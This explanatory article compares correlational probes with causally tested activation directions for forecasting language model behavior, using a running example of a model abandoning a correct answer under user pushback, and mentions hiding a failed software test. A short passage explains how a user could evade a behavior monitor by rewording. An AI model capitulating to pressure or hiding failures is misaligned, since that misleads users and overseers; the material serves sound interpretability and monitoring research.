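# Forecasting language model behavior: causally tested internal directions versus correlational probes

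## What a probe, an intervention and a forecast each measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, appends it to the text and computes again. Developers mostly learn how a model behaves by running it on test inputs, but no test set covers everything users will type, as Huang, Tao and colleagues point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). Researchers therefore also try to predict a model's output from the numbers the network computes on the way to it.

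Much of this work relies on directions, which are vectors in the space of a model's internal states. Researchers pick some directions because they sort labeled examples well. They keep others only after showing that removing the direction, or adding more of it, changes what the model does. This causal test takes extra work, and the question is whether a direction that passes it gives better forecasts on inputs and behaviors not used to find it.

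### Activations, layers and directions

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 48 in Gemma-3-12B). Each token starts as a vector of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. Each layer then adds two updates to this vector, one from an attention block, which carries over information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Its value at a token after a given layer is called an activation, written h, and equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

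A direction w is a vector with as many entries as h. The dot product h·w multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results to give a single number, the score. When w has length 1, the score is h's component along w. For example, with two entries instead of thousands, h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Canberra. The user objects ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") and the model switches to Sydney. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests eight models with this objection and others like it. The paper calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one a flip, and calls it a hold if the model stays correct.

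### What a probe measures

A probe is a classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe computes h·w + b, where b is a constant, and training adjusts w and b to separate the labeled examples as well as possible. To build one for the Canberra case, a researcher collects many conversations with objections, saves the activation at the last token before the model replies, labels each conversation flip or hold, and fits w and b to the activations and labels.

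The usual grade for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, explain that for a medical test this is the probability that a randomly drawn sick person scores above a randomly drawn healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three flips score 3, 2 and 0.5, and two holds score 1 and −1, the flip scores higher in five of the six flip-hold pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 1), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

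AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cutoff and doesn't change when all the scores are shifted or stretched together. This makes it useful for comparing directions whose scores run on different scales. It is less useful for someone who has to act on the scores, because it doesn't show what share of alarms will be right. Suppose a cutoff catches 80 percent of flips and wrongly flags 20 percent of holds. If 500 of 1,000 conversations end in a flip, 400 of the 500 alarms are right. If only 50 do, 40 of the 230 alarms are right, although the AUROC is the same.

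### What an intervention measures

An intervention changes h while the model runs and lets the remaining layers compute from the changed vector. Ablation removes the component along a direction of length 1:

h' = h − (h·w)w

In the small example above, removing this component gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. In the Canberra case, the researcher reruns the conversation without this component and checks whether the model still switches to Sydney.

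Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + aw

With a = 3, the example moves to (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises from 2 to 5. Here the researcher takes a conversation in which the model kept Canberra as its answer, adds the flip direction, and checks whether the answer changes.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines it as the output for the base input when chosen internal variables take the values they would have on the source input; the paper is *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to variables spread over many neurons, which is what a direction calls for. For one direction of length 1 the formula is

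h' = h_base − (h_base·w)w + (h_source·w)w

If the source has a score of −1, the example becomes (0.8, −0.6) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). The researcher might use a conversation that ended in a hold as the base and one that ended in a flip as the source, then check whether the base conversation now flips. Huang and colleagues apply the same swap to several directions at once by stacking perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of a matrix Q and computing (I − QᵀQ)h_base + QᵀQh_source, where I is the identity matrix.

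In each case the result to record is a change in behavior, such as a drop or rise in the share of conversations that flip. The probe's own score can't replace this measure, because ablating w sets that score to the same value by construction, whatever the model does. A large enough intervention will disrupt almost anything. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore measure how far each intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated, neutral sentences, and compare the directions' steering effects at the same small amount of movement. This keeps a direction from appearing more effective merely because it disturbs the model more, although, as they note, interventions that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb the task equally.

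Ablation also removes less than it may appear to. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two numbers. If the activation stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first entry, ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe and the rest of the model can still read y from the second entry. Making a property unreadable to every linear probe, which is called erasure, can require removing many directions.

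### Readable and used

The difference between information a probe can find and information the model uses first came up in research on grammar. By the late 2010s, probes could recover parts of speech and sentence structure from language models with high accuracy, but it was unclear how much of that accuracy reflected the model and how much reflected what the probe had learned on its own.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2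 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason most probes today are linear.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls but objected to this design, arguing that fixed random tags produce a task unlike natural language, which a pure memorizer does best. More recent controls target the particular shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe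 could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes beat it by 0.28 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for the Canberra case would be to shuffle flips and holds among conversations about the same question, so that a probe that had only learned which questions are hard would do no better than its control.

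A control task can show that the information is in the activation, but not whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this with an intervention in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied word prediction in BERT, another early model. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed its directions from the activations, and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how word prediction changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

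Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent, while the random control cut it to 56.5 percent. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction.

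The test covered only six properties, and some of the comparisons are hard to interpret. For instance, erasing grammatical dependencies meant removing 738 directions. Removing that many at random cut accuracy to 12.3 percent, so the further fall to 7.1 percent is weak evidence about whether BERT uses dependencies. The phrase-boundary result is more reliable, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed this information at an earlier stage, since the test can only show that information is not used from a given point in the network onward.

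Current models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into features, which are learned directions of which only a few are active at a time. Some features had both a large weight in the probe and a strong influence on the model's True or False answer. Ablating these reversed the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features with weight only in the probe reversed 6 percent, and ablating random features reversed 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the difference was smaller, with 12.2 percent reversed for features that had both properties and 8.5 percent for those with weight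 only in the probe. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode one internal state, the expertise of the audience, but steering could not change it.

### What a forecast measures

A forecast applies the score to a case whose outcome nobody has seen. At the end of the user's objection, before the model starts its second reply, a monitor computes h·w and predicts flip or hold. Once the model has written the replies, researchers can evaluate these predictions with AUROC, just as they evaluate a probe.

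A direction's decoding accuracy is how well its score classifies labeled examples. Its causal effect is how much the behavior changes when someone intervenes on the direction. Its forecasting accuracy is how well its score predicts behavior not yet observed. Someone choosing a direction before the behavior is observed can know only its decoding accuracy and, with more work, its causal effect. The question is whether causal effect is a better guide to forecasting accuracy than decoding accuracy is.

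The answer may depend on how different the new cases are from the old ones. The easiest test, and the only one an ordinary random split of the data provides, uses new prompts of the same kind. For example, a researcher fits the flip direction on some trivia questions and uses it to forecast behavior on others from the same collection, with the same sorts of objection.

Forecasting is harder when the task stays the same but the inputs change. The behavior is still a flip in the model's answer, but the objections might be in Portuguese, or the questions might be about medicine. Huang and colleagues build their tests this way. One of their tasks is to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. When they replace the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model makes more mistakes, even though the rule for a correct answer is the same.

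A probe can pass the mild test and fail this one. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of a task remained, explaining 95 percent of the variance. But when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction "put the pear onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed. The probe appears to have relied only on vision. A new probe on a later layer did respond to the swap, but its training examples included swapped instructions, so they were no longer unseen. It also explained only 33 percent of the variance on ordinary inputs.

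The early-layer probe also had no useful causal effect, since pushing activations along its direction did not move the robot's actions toward those of a later stage in the task. It still detected situations unlike the training data, and was competitive with detectors built for that purpose. A direction can evidently be useful for prediction without being a good way to control behavior. However, the steering test covered five demonstrations and one injection layer, so it does not rule out an effect elsewhere.

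Forecasting new behaviors is the most demanding case. For example, one might use the flip direction to forecast whether the model will praise a bad essay or hide a failed software test from the user. A behavior counts as unseen only if no example of it was used to find, tune or validate the direction, including to choose the layer that forecasts it best. New behaviors are not always clearly distinct from altered inputs. Giving in to a user's distress and giving in to a cited expert may be the same behavior or different ones, and a claim about transfer depends on which its author means.

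Huang and colleagues ask whether features that contribute causally to a model's answers on familiar data also predict its behavior on altered, unfamiliar inputs. One reason to expect this is that a variable through which the input affects the output should keep its predictive value as long as the model works the same way. But when the model shows a new behavior, it may no longer be working that way.

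## The argument that causes forecast better, and its conditions

The idea that causes keep their predictive value is older than language models. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, gave it an influential statistical form. They consider an outcome Y, a list of possible predictors, and data from several environments, such as different hospitals or different experiments. If a set of predictors S contains all the direct causes of Y, then in every environment

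Y = g(X_S, ε)

where X_S stands for the values of those predictors, g is a fixed function and ε is random noise with the same distribution everywhere. The predictors may take quite different values in a new environment, but the probability of Y given those values stays the same. Economists had discussed this property since the 1940s under the name autonomy.

In one of their examples, the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in gene-knockout experiments than in ordinary data. But at any given activity level of a second gene, YPL273W, the activity of YMR321C had about the same distribution in both. Someone who knows YPL273W's activity can therefore make the same forecast for YMR321C with or without the knockouts.

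Peters and colleagues use the property to search for causes by looking for sets of predictors whose relation to Y holds in all environments. The argument for causally validated directions goes in reverse, from a variable that an intervention has shown to be a cause to the prediction that its relation to Y will hold on new inputs. This follows only if the set of predictors S contains all the direct causes of Y and nothing interferes with Y itself. Peters and colleagues warn that a set that omits some causes or includes indirect ones may not give the same predictions across environments. A direction in the middle of a network is an indirect cause of the reply, and usually one of many.

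### Mediators and screening off

In a language model, X is the input text, Y is the behavior (a flip, say), and M is an internal variable, such as the score along a direction. M is a mediator if X affects Y through it. It screens off the input if

P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

which means that the text adds nothing to the forecast for someone who already knows M. Under full mediation, all of the text's effect on Y passes through M, so changing the text while holding M at its old value leaves the probability of a flip where it was. Under partial mediation some of the effect takes other routes, and the probability can still move.

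Full mediation is what makes a forecast safe against new inputs. Write P for probabilities in the fitting data and P′ for those after a distribution shift. The probability of a flip among new cases in which M has the value m is an average over the texts x that produce this value:

P′(Y | m) = Σ P(Y | m, x) P′(x | m)

If the model still works the same way, the shift can change only the weights P′(x | m), which give the share of each text. Under full mediation P(Y | m, x) is the same for every x, so the weights make no difference and P′(Y | m) equals P(Y | m). Now take a cue C that accompanies the behavior but has no effect on it. Even if M screens off C, the forecast from C alone is

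P′(Y | c) = Σ P(Y | m) P′(m | c)

where the sum runs over the values of M. This depends on how often the cue and the mediator occur together, which new inputs can easily change.

M can satisfy the screening-off equation without being a cause. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes a similar idea, the Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that makes all other predictors uninformative about the outcome. A Markov blanket can include effects of the outcome as well as its causes. In a network, a second direction that exactly copied M would also satisfy the equation on the fitting data, even if no later layer used it, but an intervention can distinguish it from M.

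For the next token, the complete state of a transformer layer, meaning its activations at every token position, screens off the input exactly. Each layer works only from the activations that the previous layer produced, so the text can affect the next token only through that state. For a whole reply, the state must also include the prompt's activations in the lower layers, because new tokens pass through those layers and draw on those activations. But the complete state is hardly a usable measure. For a conversation of 500 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, it consists of about two million numbers, and turning them into an exact forecast amounts to running the rest of the model.

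Projecting an activation vector onto a direction gives a single number, usually from a single position. That number leaves out the rest of the vector and everything at other positions, which later attention blocks can still use. So one direction rarely screens off the input, and it usually mediates only part of the input's effect on the output.

We can therefore expect a mediator to forecast well on new inputs only if three conditions hold. First, the mechanism leading from M to Y must stay the same. Further training, a different sampling setting, or a new rule for what counts as a flip can change it, and these changes come close to what Peters and colleagues mean by interfering with Y. If the developer leaves all of this alone, the network computes the same function, but the relation between M and Y can still change because the new inputs change the parts of the state that the direction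 leaves out.

The second condition, that M carries most of the effect on the new inputs as well as the old ones, is therefore the harder one to meet.

The third condition is that M varies across the new cases. Suppose M is 1 in every new conversation and 85 percent of them end in a flip. Always forecasting a flip is right 85 percent of the time, but every conversation gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The relation between M and Y still holds, but M can't help anyone decide which conversations to check.

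### One mediator, one cue and two shifts

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 conversations like the Canberra one, half of which end in a flip. The researcher turns the scores of two directions, M and C, into forecasts of 1 (flip) or 0 (hold). Ablating M changes how often the model flips, and M's forecast is right in 850 cases. C marks questions about little-known countries. Ablating C doesn't change how often the model flips, but C's forecast is right in 950 cases because the researcher happened to take most of the flips from a list of obscure capitals and most of the holds from a list of famous ones. The researcher would choose C based on decoding accuracy.

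A first batch of 1,000 new conversations uses only questions from the obscure list, and half the conversations again end in a flip. C now forecasts a flip every time and is right in 500 cases. M works as before and is right in 850.

In a second batch, the questions range from famous to obscure, and the users also argue for a wrong answer. In half of the conversations, the model's reply depends on M, as before. In the other half, it depends on the content of the user's argument instead, and M is right only half the time. M's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675. In both halves, the model is more likely to change its answer when the capital is obscure, so C is still right in 80 percent of cases.

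| Conversations | Mediator M | Cue C |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 85% | 95% |
| First shift: obscure questions only | 85% | 50% |
| Second shift: half through another route | 67.5% | 80% |

If M errs at the same rate on flips and holds, its AUROC equals its accuracy in each row, counting ties as half. The second route can change the ranking even if it is uncommon. If it handles a share r of the new cases, M's accuracy is 0.85 − 0.35r, which falls below 80 percent once r exceeds one seventh (about 14 percent). An ablation on the original 1,000 conversations would give the same result whichever shift came next.

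C's higher accuracy in the fitting data also shows that M did not screen off C there. If it had, M would have contained all the information C carried about the outcome, and C could not have been more accurate. In this example, C's lead comes from how the researcher collected the conversations, and it disappears with better data. But a cue can also lead because it tracks a cause of flipping that M misses, and then it may remain useful. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from decoding accuracy alone.

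### What an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for causal evidence in research on how language models work internally. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in the same case if something had been different.

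Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a request, as their running example. Activations may predict refusals without helping to produce them, because an earlier layer might represent some other concept that influences both. An intervention can rule this out for the tested conditions. But they say this does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

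Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail elsewhere. An intervention rules out more of these explanations than a probe's accuracy, which rules out few. This is their reply to researchers who prefer to judge methods by a simpler measure, success on well-chosen test tasks. They also want the field to adopt the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one population should hold in another. They leave open whether this theory could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

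This is a good argument for testing directions causally, but it does not show that tested directions forecast better. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention can show that a component is sufficient to shift behavior on average even when other pathways could do the same, as in the second shift above. They also cite failures of both probes and interventions. Probes fail under distribution shift, but steering vectors also become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's stored facts stop working when someone rephrases the question. *Position* states in the abstract for its conference version that interventions support claims about cause and effect "but not necessarily predictions of model behaviour". Joshi and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their framework can identify in advance which shifts will cause failures.

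They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supported, such as saying that a model "encodes" something when a probe had only decoded it. The share was 47 percent when they excused conventional phrasing. These figures are rough because language models rated the claims and agreed only moderately with each other.

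### Sixteen prediction tasks

If causes forecast better under distribution shift, the advantage should also appear outside language models. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, looked for it in 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task uses a table in which most rows describe people and the columns are features such as age or occupation. The data in each task divide naturally into domains. For example, the unemployment task tests models on people without a high school diploma after training them on people with more education, and the income task tests them on a new region of the United States.

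Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The larger set of arguably causal features also includes those whose effect is plausible but uncertain and those that the outcome may also influence. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17 features, including those four. It also includes weight, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six other features, among them high blood pressure and heart disease, are anti-causal, meaning the outcome affects them.

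For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned them using only data from the training domains. They then measured accuracy in the training domains and in the new one. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

Models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both settings on all 16 tasks. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the strictly causal ones on all 16. On seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome.

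Using only the causal features also didn't generally reduce the drop in accuracy in new domains, which might have justified their lower accuracy. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The reverse was true only for predicting hospital deaths, because the models there always predicted the more common outcome. On 15 tasks, the drop with the arguably causal set was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

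Five tasks had anti-causal features. Predictors using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks.

Sorting features by hand invites mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to check how robust the findings were. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. The only exception to the main finding was ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt. Predictions for new schools were more accurate when the models were not given the skill being tested, even though that skill clearly affects whether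 a student gets the answer right.

Nastl and Hardt also applied Peters and colleagues' own method to the six tasks that had suitable data. On four of them it rejected every set of features, finding none whose relation to the outcome stayed the same across the training domains. On a fifth it identified no causes. On the sixth, unemployment, it selected two features, one of which was whether the person had worked the previous week. Nastl and Hardt class that feature as an effect of being unemployed. In samples this large (over 120,000 rows for the income task), a statistical test can reject a set because of small differences. Still, the four rejections suggest that the tables did not contain all the causes the theory requires, or that the causes worked differently in different places.

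Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. They point out that it concerns the worst case. Let θ stand for a predictor's coefficients, and let Q range over all the distributions that arbitrarily large changes to the features could produce. Under the theory's conditions, the coefficients based on the causes are

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[loss]

that is, the ones whose largest average error over all these distributions is the smallest. A predictor can have the best worst case and still lose under mild changes, because it gives up information that would have remained good. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the highest accuracy only when the shift affected nothing but the anti-causal features, and only when it was strong.

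### From tables to networks

The experiment compares a model trained only on the causal features with one trained on all the features, including the causal ones. The choice between a causally validated direction and a probe is similar. The validated direction is like a causal set with only one member, while a probe on the full activation can put weight on that direction and any others that help. If the analogy holds, the probe should forecast better under ordinary shifts.

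The tables also show how non-causal information can remain useful. In the income task, accuracy in the new region fell when Nastl and Hardt removed marital status, although they had found no research linking it causally to personal income. They suggest that marital status and income are both associated with social and economic status, which no column records. Similarly, a cue in a network can stand in for causes that a single direction misses, as C does in the second shift.

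Networks differ from these tables in ways that favor causal evidence. Nastl and Hardt had to judge from the literature what causes what, and some causes were missing from their data. With a network, researchers can record every activation and test by intervention whether a direction matters. If one direction carries too little of the effect, they can look for others and use them together. A forecast made before the reply cannot use effects of the reply, so it has no direct equivalent of the anti-causal features that helped prediction in the tables. Those features explain only part of the result, though, because 11 of the 16 tasks had none.

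The kind of shift matters at least as much. Regions and schools differ in many small ways that nobody designed to mislead a predictor. When a shift does target a cue, relying on that cue can be dangerous. Nastl and Hardt mention a well-known attempt to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using asthma as a sign of low risk would have meant sending these patients home without the care that had kept their risk low.

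People who test language models often create such shifts on purpose, for example by keeping the task the same and changing the wording or format, which removes the cues and leaves the mediator in place. These tests favor the causally validated direction by design, and Huang and colleagues' tests on altered inputs are largely of this kind. A user trying to get past a monitor may defeat a probe that relies on wording just by changing the wording, but if the monitor reads a mediator, the user will look for inputs that produce the behavior by another route.

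## Fitting a direction to read a behavior or to change it

Some methods of finding a direction are better suited to reading a behavior than to changing it. The mean difference, the Fisher discriminant and trained probes need only saved activations and their labels y (in the Canberra case, 1 for a flip and 0 for a hold). Distributed alignment search (DAS) also needs the running model, because it fits a direction to the results of interventions.

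### Fitting to labels

The mean difference is

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation before a flip and μ₀ the average before a hold. It takes no account of how much the activations vary within each group. It is also the most common steering vector.

The Fisher discriminant adjusts for that variation:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate among conversations with the same outcome, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, so a coordinate that barely varies within the groups gets a large weight. Sadeghi and Becker note that when both groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

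Activations have thousands of coordinates, often more than there are labeled examples, and then Σ_W has no inverse. Adding a constant λ to every variance solves this:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

A large λ swamps the differences between variances and brings w_λ back to the mean difference. A small one keeps most of Fisher's adjustment.

A ridge probe arrives at the same family by another route. It chooses w and b to minimize

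average of (h·w + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With labels of 0 and 1, the resulting w points in the same direction as w_λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares, an unregularized probe. A logistic probe instead turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(h·w + b)), and minimizes

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Logistic regression finds the Fisher direction when the two groups are Gaussian with equal covariance, there is plenty of data, and there is no regularization penalty. With fewer examples than coordinates and almost no penalty, it tends toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

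### Weights and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings had already found the difference between these directions. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the brain signal.

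Haufe and colleagues therefore separate a decoder's weights, which they call a filter, from the activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. For a linear decoder, multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, Σ_h, gives the pattern up to a constant:

a = Σ_h w

In another of their examples, two conditions differ by 3 units on one channel and not at all on the other. The Fisher discriminant is (1, 2). It gives the uninformative channel twice the weight because the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The formula turns (1, 2) into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

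The same operation turns any Fisher discriminant into the mean difference, as Sadeghi and Becker show. This is a reason to read with the discriminant and steer with the mean difference. The discriminant is a filter, and computing h·w applies it to read the signal. Steering with the filter (1, −1) in the heartbeat example, however, would change a channel unrelated to the signal. The pattern, here the mean difference, is a better guess for steering, but it shows only where the signal appears, and later layers may use only part of it.

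### Fitting to interventions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The method starts with a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. The researcher computes what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from a different input. DAS then looks for the part of the network's activation that has the same effect on the network's output when it is swapped in the same way.

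Their small example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Replacing the algorithm's first variable with its value from the source changes the answer to true. Swapping the network's first hidden neuron in the same way only raises the output from −1.2 to −0.26, so the answer stays false, since only a positive output means true. The swap fails because the network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them across both neurons. Undoing the rotation puts each input on its own coordinate, and swapping the first coordinate then changes the answer to true.

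DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. With Q a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, as in the interchange formula given earlier, it chooses

Q = argmin average of loss(output after the swap, output the algorithm predicts)

where the average runs over many pairs of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues score the result by the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree, and reached 100 percent on two tasks, one of which was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in being matched or unmatched. For the Canberra case, Q would have a single row, the base would be a hold and the source a flip, and the target output would be a flip.

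The researcher must also decide how many directions to use. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes trying several values, then scores the learned directions on swaps held out of training. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of directions along with the rotation.

The DAS objective rewards only changes in the output and has no term for how well h·w separates flips from holds. An intervention can sometimes produce those changes through routes that the model does not normally use.

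### An example with two coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that vary independently within each class (flips and holds). On average, flips are 1 higher than holds on the first coordinate and 0.1 higher on the second. The within-class variances are 1 and 0.01, respectively. The later layers use only the first coordinate.

The mean difference is (1, 0.1), and the Fisher discriminant is (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10). The groups are one standard deviation apart on each coordinate, so both coordinates are equally informative. The discriminant uses both, while the mean difference almost ignores the second because its values are small.

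For Gaussian groups with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d′ is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by their shared standard deviation. For the discriminant, the gap is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 and the variance is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, so d′ is 1.41 and the AUROC is 0.84. For the mean difference, d′ is 1.01 and the AUROC is 0.76.

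The order reverses for steering, where the mean difference works better than the discriminant. A step of length 1 along the mean difference moves the first coordinate by 0.995. The same step along the discriminant moves it by only 0.0995, because nearly all of the step goes into the second coordinate. A step ten times longer would move the first coordinate far enough, but it would also push the second about a hundred standard deviations from its usual values.

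The ranking on new inputs depends on the second coordinate. The table gives the AUROC when flips and holds have the same average on that coordinate, so it no longer tracks the behavior, and when the difference between their averages changes sign. The table also includes an intermediate direction, w_λ with λ = 0.1, and the direction that DAS should find.

| Direction | AUROC on familiar inputs | First coordinate moved per unit step | AUROC if second stops tracking | AUROC if second reverses |
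|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.000 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean difference (1, 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Intermediate (1, 1) | 0.78 | 0.707 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Discriminant (1, 10) | 0.84 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If the second coordinate keeps tracking the behavior, the discriminant still beats the mean difference, 0.84 to 0.76, even though the model never uses that coordinate, which is half of what the discriminant reads. The discriminant keeps its lead as long as the second coordinate retains at least 42 percent of its original difference. We can't tell whether new inputs will break a coordinate's link with the behavior just from knowing that the later layers ignore it.

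The algebra doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers better, either. If the later layers used only the second coordinate, the discriminant would move that coordinate ten times as far per unit step as the mean difference would. Finding out which case is typical requires testing real models.

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well a range of directions w_λ read and steered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 true and false answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They fitted every direction on half of the questions or reviews and tested it on the other half.

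A direction's reading score was its AUROC. Its steering score for truthfulness was the change in how much more likely the model was to produce the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Steering effects were compared at the same amount of disturbance to neutral text, as described earlier.

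In all six combinations of model and concept, reading was best when λ was about one to three times the average within-class variance. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in that range, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger values of λ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect.

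A sweep over ten layers in each model gave the same order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not make the true answers more likely.

The sentiment results were less clear at first, because the best reading direction steered about as well as the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the direction near the reading optimum had only 22 to 54 percent of the mean difference's steering effect.

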